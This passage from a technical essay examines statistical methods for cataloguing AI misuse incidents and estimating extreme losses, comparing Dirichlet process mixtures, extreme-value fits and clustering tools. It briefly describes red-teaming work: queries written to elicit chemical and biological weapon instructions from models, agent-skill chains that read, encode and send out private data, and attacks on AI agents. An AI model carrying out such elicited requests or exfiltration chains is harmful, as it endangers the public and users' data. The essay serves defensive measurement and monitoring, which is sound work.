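Apart from the logarithms, both bounds are exp(−1/t). So if the base distribution is a power law with probability 1/y above y, the tail of each draw falls almost exponentially.

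Stick-breaking shows why. After k breaks, the remaining stick is about e^(−k/α) long. If the base distribution gives values above y a 1% chance, the first location above y typically appears around the hundredth break. With α = 1, only about e^(−100) of the stick is left by then.

This is consistent with the base distribution being the average of the draws. By Ferguson's definition, with α = 1, the probability a draw gives to that top 1% follows a Beta(0.01, 0.99) distribution. Half of all draws give the region less than 10⁻³⁰, but a few give it a large weight, which brings the mean up to 1%.

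Forecasts average over draws, so they keep some of the base distribution's tail. After n records, the next one opens a new cluster, drawn from the base distribution, with probability α/(α + n). Suppose α = 1 and a new cluster would produce a loss above $1 billion with probability 1 in 1,000. This adds 1 in 201,000 to the forecast probability of such a loss after 200 records, and about 1 in 2 million after 2,000. The analyst supplied the original 1 in 1,000, and its contribution shrinks as ordinary records accumulate, even though they provide no evidence about extremes.

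### Mixtures with only one tail index

Using a heavy-tailed kernel doesn't solve the problem either. *On Posterior Consistency of Tail Index for Bayesian Kernel Mixture Models* (Li, Lin and Dunson, 2015) studies location-scale mixtures, in which clusters differ in centre and width but share one kernel shape. It proves that in most such mixtures, including Dirichlet process mixtures, every distribution the model can produce has the same tail index. If the true index is different, the model's estimate won't converge to it, however much data there is.

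For Dirichlet process mixtures, the theorem requires a continuous base distribution in which the cluster centres are symmetric around zero. It also has a condition on the tails of the distributions for centres and for widths. Write T(x) for the probability above x in either one. Each must meet one of two conditions:

- T(x) × log x / log log x has no upper limit as x grows, so the tail is very heavy;
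- T(x) × log x × (log log x)^c goes to zero for some c > 1, so the tail is thinner than that.

Only tails that fall at about the rate 1/log x satisfy neither condition, and hardly anyone would choose one. The usual base distribution for a Gaussian mixture has much thinner tails than these. For a finite mixture with an unknown number of components, the base distribution only has to be continuous.

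With the usual base distribution, the mixture has the same tail index as its kernel. A Gaussian kernel's tail falls faster than any power, so its index is infinite. A Student-t kernel with three degrees of freedom has an index of τ = 3. If the true index is 1.2, then far enough into the tail, a thousandfold increase in the level reduces the true probability of exceeding it by a factor of about 4,000, while the Student-t model's probability falls by a factor of a billion. The analyst would have to know the true index in advance to choose the right kernel.

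A model can fit well overall and still make this error. Li, Lin and Dunson cite an earlier proof by Surya Tokdar that a Dirichlet process mixture of Gaussians can converge to a heavy-tailed distribution, even one with τ below 1. The two results are compatible because the usual measures of fit weight events by their probability. A model can be wrong by a factor of 3,500 about the probability of a 1-in-52,000 event and lose very little accuracy on those measures.

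### A process that keeps the tail

Li, Lin and Dunson left open what happens in a wider family of processes when the base distribution has a power-law tail. Palacios Ramírez, de Carvalho and Gutiérrez Inostroza (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Pitman-Yor Mixture Models*, answered part of the question with the stable process, which is a Pitman–Yor process with concentration α = 0. In their model the clusters differ in width, and the base distribution for the widths has tail index τ₀. The mixture then has a power-law tail with index

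τ = τ₀/d

where d is the discount. With τ₀ = 0.6 and d = 0.5, for instance, τ is 1.2. The reason is that the jth largest cluster has a weight of roughly j^(−1/d). The largest cluster with a width above y typically ranks around y^τ₀, so its weight is about y^(−τ₀/d).

The result holds under these conditions:

- The discount lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- The base distribution gives widths above σ a probability of L(σ)σ^(−τ₀), where L changes more slowly than any power of σ and does not fall towards zero.
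- The positive part of the kernel has a finite moment of order τ₀.
- The kernel's own tail is negligible compared with the base distribution's tail raised to the power 1/d.

A Gaussian kernel meets the last two conditions. Because τ₀ and d can both have priors, the data can influence the tail index. The 2024 version extends the result to a larger family, in which the Dirichlet process is the only member that does not preserve a heavy tail.

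In a simulation, Palacios Ramírez and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 records from a power law with τ = 1 and compared the fits between the 95th and 99th percentiles. With an Erlang kernel (a gamma distribution with a whole-number shape parameter), the stable-process mixture estimated the tail accurately and the Dirichlet process mixture clearly underestimated it, although both fitted the bulk of the data about equally well. A Dirichlet process mixture with a power-law kernel overestimated the tail. Its base distribution for the exponents reached down to zero, which gives the whole mixture a tail index of zero and makes extreme losses far too likely.

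This comparison favours the stable process, but it stops where each data set still has about ten records left, so it doesn't test an event with a probability of 1 in 52,000. A team that adopts the method should also fit the severity mixture separately. Otherwise, one discount would control both the size of the worst losses and the rate at which new categories appear, and there is no reason to link the two.

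### Fitting only the largest losses

It is simpler to model severity apart from category:

P(category k and loss > x) = P(category k) × P(loss > x, given category k)

The clustering model supplies the first factor, and a model of losses supplies the second. The standard choice for large losses is the generalized Pareto distribution, fitted only to losses above a threshold u:

P(loss > x, given loss > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/s)^(−1/ξ)

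Here s is a scale and ξ is 1/τ when the tail is a power law. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes an exponential distribution, and if ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. The average loss is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, and the variance is infinite when ξ is 1/2 or more. Extreme-value theory justifies the formula, because the excesses of any distribution with a power-law tail approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises.

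Using different models above and below a threshold is useful for a catalogue of misuse, even though Li, Lin and Dunson call it artificial. The separation keeps hundreds of small losses from making a billion-dollar loss look impossible.

The price is a very small sample. In the earlier example, only 15 of 200 losses exceed $1 million. For a simple power law, the usual estimate of τ, named after Bruce Hill, is

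τ ≈ k / [log(x₁/u) + log(x₂/u) + … + log(xₖ/u)]

where k is the number of losses above the threshold. Its standard error is about τ/√k, or 0.31 here, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.8. The chance of a loss above $1 billion could then be anything from 1 in 820 to 1 in 3.3 million. Raising the threshold to $10 million makes the theory more accurate but leaves about one loss.

With a vague prior, averaging over the uncertainty in τ instead of using the best estimate raises the estimated chance of a loss above $1 billion from 1 in 52,000 to 1 in 9,600. The estimate rises because small values of τ raise the chance much more than large values lower it. If several categories have similar tails, a hierarchical model can also share information about τ among them, which helps when each has only a few large losses.

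Reporting rules determine how many large losses a team can use. A database limited to events above SB 53's $1 billion threshold would probably contain nothing to fit. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with a €100,000 threshold in the European Union's rules for technology incidents at financial firms. In the example, about half of all losses would exceed €100,000, so the analyst could try several higher thresholds.

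Selective reporting can also distort the tail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page warns that the AI Incident Database relies on voluntary reports and has some sampling bias. If the chance that someone reports a loss of size x grows in proportion to x^0.2, the reported losses will have a tail index 0.2 below the true one. Over a thousandfold increase in loss size, that alone inflates the estimated tail probability about fourfold.

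### Mixtures with several tails

A third approach puts the mixture on the tail index itself:

P(loss > x, given loss > u) = w₁(x/u)^(−τ₁) + w₂(x/u)^(−τ₂) + …

The component with the smallest exponent eventually dominates the tail, however little weight it has. Suppose a thousandth of the losses above $1 million come from a component with τ = 0.1 and the rest have τ = 1.2. The extra component triples the chance of a loss above $1 billion, but a sample of 15 losses would almost certainly include none from it.

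Li, Lin and Dunson therefore give the smallest exponent its own weight and force all the others to be larger. They prove that the estimated tail index then converges to the true one as the number of records n grows, under three conditions. First, the true distribution must itself be a mixture of power laws in which a single term dominates far out in the tail. Second, the base distribution must give very little probability to exponents near zero. Third, the prior must put an upper limit on the smallest exponent and a lower limit on its weight. The upper limit must rise more slowly than log n, and the lower limit must fall to zero more slowly than the upper limit divided by log n. Convergence as n grows doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate from 15 losses.

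*Modelling heavy tail data with bayesian nonparametric mixtures* (Nieto-Barajas, 2026) gives each component its own location, shape, scale and tail parameter, so nobody has to choose a threshold. On 500 simulated records from two components, the model found both components and recovered their tail parameters, 3 and 0.5.

His first example with real data is 1,383 accident claims that users of Mexican motorways filed with an insurer in June 2012. The median claim was 6,000 pesos and the largest was 790,107. The best-fitting version of the model used a Dirichlet process and most often had 14 components. About 18% of its fitted tail parameters were below 1, 72% were between 1 and 2, and 10% were above 2. A version with a single component estimated the tail parameter at 1.11 and fitted much worse, though it took about a tenth of the time to run.

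Taken literally, a tail parameter below 1 implies an infinite average claim. The prior for the tail parameters also extends down to zero, a feature that made the power-law mixture overestimate extremes in Palacios Ramírez and colleagues' simulation. Nieto-Barajas estimates a 4.5% chance of a claim above 100,000 pesos. That corresponds to about 62 of the 1,383 claims, so the estimate is useful for large claims but much less so for catastrophic ones. Few categories of AI misuse have close to 62 large losses with known amounts.

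### Adding expert scenarios

When a category has no extreme cases, the remaining source of information is expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely each level was over five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organizations and governments make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

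These answers describe a whole kind of risk over five years, so they need converting before they can inform a severity model. Suppose experts give catastrophic harm a 2% chance and the category has about 1,000 incidents in that time. The chance per incident is then about 1 in 50,000. This calculation assumes that a single incident causes the catastrophe, so it doesn't apply if harm builds up over many incidents. The answers are also coarse because they are in whole percentage points, which makes 1% the smallest answer above zero.

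Expert opinion is easy to combine with data under a power law. Suppose experts believe that one in ten losses above $1 million exceeds $100 million, which implies τ = 0.5. The team gives this opinion the weight of five losses and adds it to the 15 it has observed. The chance of a loss above $1 billion rises from 1 in 9,600 to about 1 in 2,800. Because the expert opinion more than triples the estimate, the team should report the result with and without it.

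### Forecasting rare behaviour from tests

Developers who test AI models can collect much better data about rare failures than a news archive provides. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme-value methods to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to catch. They measured the probability p that a query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that produces no harmful answer in a test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one.

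Their misuse experiments covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each, all intended to elicit instructions for making it. Jones and colleagues then divided the queries into small test sets and separate, much larger "deployment" sets, and used each test set to forecast the highest p in the matching deployment set. The method works as follows:

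1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test set.
3. Fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher score.
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment set.

The straight line means −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold. Suppose the highest p is 1 in 8.9 million among 100 queries and 1 in 163,000 among 1,000. Then −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 16 to 12. Reducing it by a quarter twice more gives 9 and then 6.75, so the forecast for the highest p is 1 in 8,100 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 850 among 100,000.

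The comparison method fitted a Gaussian to all the scores, much like the Gaussian for losses above. The results cover four Claude models, test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

| | Ten highest scores | Gaussian for all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts based on the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. With test sets of 900 queries and deployment sets of 90,000, that figure was 86% for misuse. These are good results for an extrapolation over two orders of magnitude, and the lower share of underestimates matters most for safety. But if the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

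Jones and colleagues note that the forecasts depend on which ten queries happen to score highest, and that a test set may be too small to reveal the extreme tail. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt. It forecasts how often a predefined behaviour will occur but doesn't measure the harm that behaviour does. It suits failed test cases better than incident reports, because nobody knows p for the reports.

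### Five grades of severity

For most incidents, severity is available only as a grade. MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates each type of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, gave the experts in its risk survey detailed definitions for a closely related scale:

| Grade | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Under $10,000 | None to minor injuries |
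| 2, minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3, substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4, severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths |
| 5, catastrophic | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

The top grade covers both a $100 billion loss and a $10 trillion loss, and both two million deaths and human extinction. Grade 4 covers an even wider range of physical harm, from about a hundred casualties to a million deaths. The financial scale also has no grade for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

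A mixture that treats the grades as ordinary numbers makes the step from 4 to 5 equal to the step from 1 to 2, and it cannot represent a loss beyond the top grade. A better method treats each grade as a range, so a grade of 3 contributes P(loss > $1 million) − P(loss > $100 million) to the likelihood. But wide ranges leave little information about the tail. With τ = 1.2, only about one in 250 losses above $1 million reaches grade 4. Among 200 losses of all sizes, the chance of at least one above $100 million is 0.2% under the Gaussian and 6% under the power law, so the graded records would usually look the same under both.

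Errors in the grades make this worse. In MIT's pilot study, two expert reviewers rated ten incidents on ten types of harm and reached an agreement score of only 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that spot checks of an earlier version of the tracker suggested that about 20% of incidents may have a severity grade one or two points away from a human's. On the financial scale, one point can mean a hundredfold difference. If reviewers mistakenly raised 5% of grade 3 losses to grade 4, a set of 200 losses would contain on average about 0.8 false grade 4s, compared with 0.06 real ones under the power law.

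The grades aren't interchangeable across types of harm either, and Mylius does not treat a 4 for privacy as equivalent to a 4 for physical harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* page, "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an analyst should not count every negligible grade as a small loss. Some tails have almost no data. Only one incident is graded above negligible for direct environmental damage, according to the initiative's *Harm Severity* page.

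The tracker's method has one feature worth copying. According to Mylius, it identifies harms in one step and rates them in another, using structured facts without the original reports' commentary, which had contributed to errors. A catalogue could go further and record the amount of harm itself, with lower and upper limits when the exact figure is unknown. Anyone could then convert the amounts into grades later, which is useful because the amounts can't be recovered from grades alone.

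### A catastrophe in a mild category

Even when each record includes the loss, a Dirichlet process mixture may group a billion-dollar scam with ordinary ones. Suppose a cluster holds 400 scams with the loss distribution from the first example, and each record has 50 numbers for its text and one for its loss. Let the kernel's variance be 1 in each dimension (after rescaling) and a new cluster's predictive variance be 10, with α = 1. A new report has a loss of $1 billion, but its text is typical of the cluster.

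The loss alone favours a new cluster by about 760,000 to 1. But the text favours the old cluster by about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ to 1, and its size favours it by another factor of 400. The combined odds are nearly a trillion to one that the model puts the catastrophic report in the same cluster as the ordinary scams.

That may be the right category, since the fraudsters could have used the same method. But it is a mistake to take the severity forecast from the cluster as well. If an analyst refits the Gaussian to all 401 losses, the mean rises from 5 to 5.01 and the standard deviation from 0.70 to 0.73. The estimated chance that the next loss exceeds $1 billion is then 1 in 49 million, even though one of the 401 losses just did.

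A record can also look mild because the worst did not happen. Gomez and colleagues used ten cases to test rules for escalating incidents. In one, a platform for AI agents exposed its database. The actual harm was grade 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. Older severity data mix actual and potential harm. According to the AI Incident Database, "severe" in CSET's first scheme includes cases in which people were almost killed. A loss model needs separate fields for actual and potential harm, or near misses will distort its estimate of the harm that occurred.

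Splitting a large harm into many records can hide its severity. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour at its peak. Each image alone might rate only 2 or 3. Even after they combined related cases, the harm reached grade 3 in several categories on the quantified scale but grade 4 in none, and the scale had no way to add up grades across categories.

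Their proposed rules include a short list of events that trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. This approach is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. A catalogue can apply such a list to each record as it arrives, before clustering, so that the alert does not depend on which cluster the record joins.

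## Testing the model on past records and against simpler methods

Nobody appears to have published a Dirichlet process mixture fitted to AI misuse reports or incidents, so nobody has measured how many reports of a new kind of misuse the model needs before it creates a cluster for them. People group such records with other methods. The AI Incident Database examined its news coverage with topic modelling and density-based clustering, and *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) sorted harmful chatbot responses into groups and subgroups with k-means.

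### The nearest applications

The closest application to AI misuse comes from cybersecurity. In *Nested Dirichlet models for unsupervised attack pattern detection in honeypot data*, Sanna Passino, Mantziou and colleagues (2023) clustered the commands that intruders typed into honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attacks. Each session is treated as one record with one "intent", because analysts prefer a single label to a blend of topics. The extended version puts no limit on the number of intents or the size of the vocabulary, so a command that nobody has used before can still count as evidence.

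The models found an unusual variant of the Mirai malware that traditional topic models missed. The variant tries to take over existing cryptocurrency-mining systems. This result is encouraging because a familiar attack with a new aim is easy to overlook. But some of the proposed models fix the number of intents in advance, so the discovery may be due more to how the models represent commands than to allowing an unlimited number of intents. Commands are also much more uniform than journalists' accounts of an incident.

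Within AI safety, *Embracing Ambiguity* (Long, 2025) proposes a dependent Dirichlet process mixture for the harm scores of a language model's outputs. The scores vary with the prompt and with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the outputs are. Each cluster is a pattern of scores, so the clusters can show that a language model has several distinct ways of becoming harmful, but they do not define kinds of misuse. *Probabilistic Modeling for Novelty Detection with Applications to Fraud Identification* (2019) uses an ordinary Dirichlet process mixture to detect anomalies.

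*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) decided against full Bayesian clustering on the grounds that it would have too many parameters for small samples. Instead, it treats the number of groups of similar test prompts as unknown, draws that number, and then forms the groups with a simple algorithm. The objection is strong for a few hundred incidents with long embeddings, but weaker once an analyst has reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions.

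### Finding unlabelled failures in machines

In *Prognostics of Multisensor Systems with Unknown and Unlabeled Failure Modes*, Fu, Disanayaka Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2026) ran a test that resembles the catalogue problem. They used records of machines that ran until they broke, and the model had to infer the number of failure modes without any labels. They combined a Dirichlet process mixture of the sensor readings with a neural network that predicts how long each machine will run before it fails.

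The two parts take turns. The mixture assigns machines to clusters, and the network uses those clusters in its predictions. The algorithm then proposes new clusters and tries merging pairs, keeping a merge only if it raises this score:

score = silhouette − ω × prediction error

The silhouette runs from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are compact and far apart. The weight ω sets how much prediction matters. If separating two clusters doesn't improve the predictions, the algorithm is less likely to keep them apart.

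Fu and colleagues simulated machines with eight sensors and two to four failure modes. They also used a NASA data set of simulated aircraft engines that fail in either the compressor or the fan, with 100 engines for training and 100 for testing. The table shows how many failure modes each version found. The number in brackets is the normalized mutual information between those modes and the true ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

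| Data | True modes | Mixture judged by its statistical fit | Judged by prediction error | Judged by the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated machines | 2 | 1 (0.00) | 3 (0.82) | 2 (1.00) |
| Simulated machines | 3 | 1 (0.00) | 4 (0.90) | 3 (1.00) |
| Simulated machines | 4 | 1 (0.00) | 5 (0.94) | 4 (1.00) |
| Aircraft engines | 2 | (0.00) | (0.53) | (0.82) |

When judged only by its statistical fit, the mixture put every simulated machine in one cluster. High dimension may be part of the reason. A simulated machine lasts about 190 cycles on average, so eight sensors give a record of roughly 1,500 numbers. Chandra and colleagues proved that some Gaussian mixtures collapse into one cluster as records get longer. The algorithm also starts from a single cluster, so it may have failed to find a better grouping.

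On the engines, the combined version's typical prediction error was 18.6 cycles, compared with 42.6 for the version judged by fit. Two earlier methods that used the true labels had errors of 17.7 and 19.8, so the combined version did about as well without labels.

It is less clear that prediction fixed the clustering. In the simulation with three modes, the algorithm still found all three when ω was 0.0001. At that weight, an error of 13.6 cycles lowers the score by about 0.001, which is tiny compared with the silhouette. A version that uses the silhouette alone might have done just as well, but Fu and colleagues do not report one.

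They also added a third failure mode partway through a simulation. The combined version detected it soon after it appeared and matched the true modes perfectly. The version judged by fit scored 0.00 for matching the true modes, but its prediction error was almost the same (12.5 cycles against 12.4). Accurate forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a model has found the right categories.

The model also found a false category in the engine data. To give all records the same length, Fu and colleagues cut long ones and padded short ones by repeating the last reading. The model then split compressor failures into a minor and a severe group, possibly because of the padding. When they stretched or compressed the records to a common length, the model found the correct two categories. Very short reports could cause the same error in a misuse catalogue.

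A catalogue could also judge clusters by an outcome, such as which safeguard stopped the misuse. But few incident reports contain an outcome as easy to measure as an engine's lifetime, which is known for every engine in the training data.

### Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying Claude conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, and k-means groups the summaries by their embeddings. A language model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, which can be many thousands.

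In the main accuracy test, Clio recovered the topics of 19,476 synthetic chats with 94% accuracy, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 chats about concerning topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the synthetic chats worse.

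Neither figure measures how well Clio finds new categories. Clio formed the small clusters by itself, but the researchers then gave it the true list of 20 or 18 broad topics to sort them into. They also ran Clio without the list and found the resulting categories sensible, though one catch-all covered both complex topics and technical troubleshooting.

Clio's results on real misuse are more persuasive. It found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unanticipated problems after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's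 US elections.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for identifying "a single example of extreme misuse". For general research, Clio protects privacy by discarding clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic lifts those minimums for safety work, but k-means still groups an unusual conversation with its nearest neighbours. In the paper's cost example, an average cluster has 100 conversations, so the cluster's title would normally describe the other 99 and not the unusual one.

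Scoring each conversation can help where clustering cannot. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5. On 200 conversations, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. They used the scores to find weaknesses in existing safety classifiers, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

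They also found that k-means worked surprisingly well because conversations form a continuous spread rather than separate groups. If misuse is spread the same way, a Dirichlet process mixture has no correct number of clusters to find, and the number it produces will depend mostly on how wide the kernel allows clusters to be.

Published accounts of Clio's later use are mostly about other subjects. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study that applied Clio to more than four million conversations to see which economic tasks people use Claude for. The system presented in *URANIA* adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published results. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, a result that has a 1% chance of appearing without a particular conversation can have at most about a 2.7% chance with it, plus a small allowance.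 This limit rules out reliable warnings from a single record, so a company that also wants such warnings needs a separate analysis for its safety staff.

### Density clustering and its leftovers

Several recent systems for grouping AI failures use HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds regions where records lie close together. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters. HDBSCAN labels records outside the dense regions "noise".

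Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, search for questions that a language model answers wrongly and then group the failures. They embed each question together with a description of the error, since embedding the question alone would tend to group failures by subject. A language model then describes each cluster by comparing its typical failures with those at its edge and with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. Cataloguers could use the same comparison to write definitions, because it shows where a category ends.

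Across five tested models, HDBSCAN labelled between 32% and 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found as noise. Huang and colleagues treat a low noise rate as a sign of clean results, but a new category of misuse would start in that noise. They also found that models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86, and take this as evidence that weaker models fail in more ways. But a higher error rate also gives HDBSCAN more failures to cluster, which could by itself raise the number of clusters.

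Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compared the declared behavior of 49,943 agent skills with their actual behavior and found 250,706 mismatches. Agent skills are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, such as reading files or sending data. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN grouped 164,082 of the mismatches into 137 clusters and left the other 86,624 (34.6%) as noise.

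A fixed rule then assigned clusters to seven known categories where possible, and a language model looked for new categories that combined several abilities. It produced four, including chains that read private data, encode it and send it out. This split seems sensible because familiar categories stay stable while new ones can appear. But Wu and colleagues had already found the four combinations in a separate sample and written detection rules for them. The full run therefore confirmed that the combinations were common enough to cluster, but it did not show that the method would have discovered them unaided. One of the four was also mostly harmless, with only 8% of its cases showing adversarial intent.

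*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test questions mainly by which AI models fail them, so a mathematics question and a science question can share a cluster if the same models get both wrong. On 1,253 hard questions and 18 models, this method left 3.0% of the questions as noise, compared with 45.2% when the clustering used only their text.

The 3.0% figure depends on giving the text a weight of 0.1. At weights of 0 and 0.3, noise rose to 20.3% and 23.7%. Saban says he chose the weight by silhouette, but both alternatives have higher silhouettes in his results. More than half of the pass/fail entries were missing, and he filled them with each model's average. The method is promising for failed test cases that a team can run on many models, but it doesn't suit incident reports, which usually involve one system and cannot be repeated on 17 others.

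FailureScope's minimum cluster size is ten, so it would label the first nine examples of a new failure as noise unless they resembled an existing cluster. A Dirichlet process mixture can give the first example its own cluster, but it has no noise label, so its small clusters contain both unusual cases of real interest and records that just didn't fit elsewhere.

### An "Other" bin that people read

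The simplest alternative is a fixed list of categories with an "Other" bin that someone checks regularly. A language model can do the first sorting, as in the tool Mylius built for the AI Incident Database. The tool stores a short reason for every decision and a confidence rating for every incident. When people add a category, it can reclassify the whole archive.

An "Other" bin handles single records better than any clustering method, because a person can recognise one alarming report without waiting for a second. Its main weakness is that the language model may file a new scheme under an existing heading. A report of a fake kidnapping staged with a cloned voice looks like ordinary fraud, so it may never reach the bin. A team can estimate how often this happens by also reading a random sample of records from the largest categories.

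The time it takes to read the reports in "Other" limits this method. If 10% of 148 incidents a quarter go to "Other", someone has to read about 15 reports. If 1% of a million flagged conversations go there, someone has to read 10,000, which would take about 333 hours at two minutes each. Even in the smaller AI Incident Database, editors still match new reports to existing incidents by hand, which limits growth and can introduce inconsistencies, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025).

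### How the methods compare

| Method | New categories | Single records | Stated uncertainty | Cost | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet process mixture | Opens clusters as needed; re-sorting can recover early reports | Can have their own cluster | A probability for every grouping | Summaries plus computing time | Exact weights, hard to explain |
| Clio | Analysts spot them among many clusters | Join the nearest cluster | None for the groupings | $48.81 per 100,000 chats | Readable titles; authorised staff can check chats |
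| ProbeLLM and the agent-skill study | Appear above a minimum size | Usually noise | A noise label | Up to about $0.10 per failing test for ProbeLLM | Written descriptions with examples |
| FailureScope | Appear at ten or more tests | Usually noise | A noise label | Every test needs results from many models | Pass/fail patterns are easy to check |
| "Other" bin | People define them | People can act on one | A confidence rating | Two model requests per incident plus reading time | A written reason for each label |

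Cost is a weak reason to choose one clustering method over the other. Summarising the conversations accounts for $45.00 of Clio's $48.81 total cost, and a Dirichlet process mixture would need similar summaries. The mixture's extra computing time matters only for very large collections or frequent re-sorting.

The mixture's clearest advantage is that it can attach a probability to each grouping. A safety team could use these probabilities, such as a 60% chance that two reports belong to a new category, to decide which clusters to read first. But they are only useful if they match how often such groupings prove correct, and with the wrong kernel the model can give high probabilities to wrong groupings. The written reasons in an "Other" system have a similar weakness, because a language model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer.

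### A replay test

A team can compare these methods on its own archive by hiding a category that it already knows and checking how soon each method finds it again:

1. Choose a category and a start date. Remove the category from the list, along with all its records from before that date.
2. Fit each method to the remaining earlier records. Choose its settings by practising on other categories, never on the hidden one.
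3. Add the later records one at a time, in the order in which they entered the catalogue.
4. Have people who don't know which category is missing judge every alert.
5. Repeat the test with other categories and start dates.

The first measure is how many hidden-category records arrive before a method puts at least two of them in a separate cluster. The second is how many false new clusters it creates per thousand records. The third is the share of severe records that it assigns to an old category without raising an alert. All methods should get the same amount of human review, since almost any method will find new misuse early if people read everything it flags.

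The test should use records in their order of entry, because a team cannot react to a report it doesn't have, though event dates are better for studying how misuse changes. The text of each record should also be the version available on the day of entry. Allmendinger and colleagues count later investigations, lawsuits and fines as part of the original incident, so an archived record may contain a cause that nobody knew at first. Under that rule, an article about such a lawsuit should not enter the test as a new incident.

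Language models can also reveal the hidden category. A model trained in 2026 may describe the missing-dog scam as a distinct scheme because its training data included the scam, whereas a model trained before the scam appeared would have described it as a request for money. The team should use older models where it can. Even then, the test will be somewhat too easy, because people have already recognised the hidden category and may have designed the catalogue's fields around it.

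People should judge the alerts because automatic judges can fail badly. In Saban's tests of attacks on AI agents, the success rate measured by a language-model judge was off by 73 to 100 percentage points for one class of attack.

### A small invented stream

In this invented example, a catalogue holds 500 ordinary fraud reports, each described by one number. The numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As in the earlier one-dimensional example, α is 1 and the base distribution for cluster centres is N(0, 10²). Fifty more reports arrive. Five belong to a hidden category, fake emergencies, and another is a garbled translation at −4.4. The remaining 44 lie within three standard deviations of the mean.

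| Hidden report | Position in the stream | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.2 | $40 million |
| 2 | 15 | 4.1 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 24 | 4.0 | $1,200 |
| 4 | 33 | 4.6 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 46 | 4.4 | $2,500 |

A one-pass Dirichlet process mixture opens a new cluster when a report lies more than about 4.16 from the centre of the old cluster. It puts the first three hidden reports with ordinary fraud, opens a new cluster for the fourth and adds the fifth to it, so the new cluster contains two hidden reports only after all five have arrived.

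The model does better if it recomputes the hidden reports' cluster probabilities after each arrival. When the third report arrives, the probability that the second and third share a new cluster is 59%, so a team that sets its alert threshold at 50% would read them then. The first report still fits ordinary fraud better. Even when the other four share a cluster, it has only about a 40% chance of belonging to that cluster.

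For comparison, suppose a language model sends hidden reports 1, 3 and 5 to "Other", along with four ordinary reports, and a person reads each one as it arrives. Density clustering has a minimum cluster size of five.

| Method | Hidden reports before a separate group | False new groups | The $40 million report | Reports to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with re-sorting | 3 | 0 | Filed with ordinary fraud | 4 |
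| One-pass mixture | 5 | 0 | Filed with ordinary fraud | 2 |
| Density clustering | At least 5 | 0 | Noise or ordinary fraud, at least at first | 5, if the cluster forms |
| "Other" bin | 3 | 0 | Read on arrival | 7 |

The "Other" bin works best on this stream if the team has time to read seven reports in 50. It finds the category as early as the re-sorted mixture does and catches the severe report. At 10,000 reports a month, the team would have to read 1,400 at the same rate, and the mixture's shorter list would become more attractive. A separate rule for large losses would catch the $40 million report under any of the methods.

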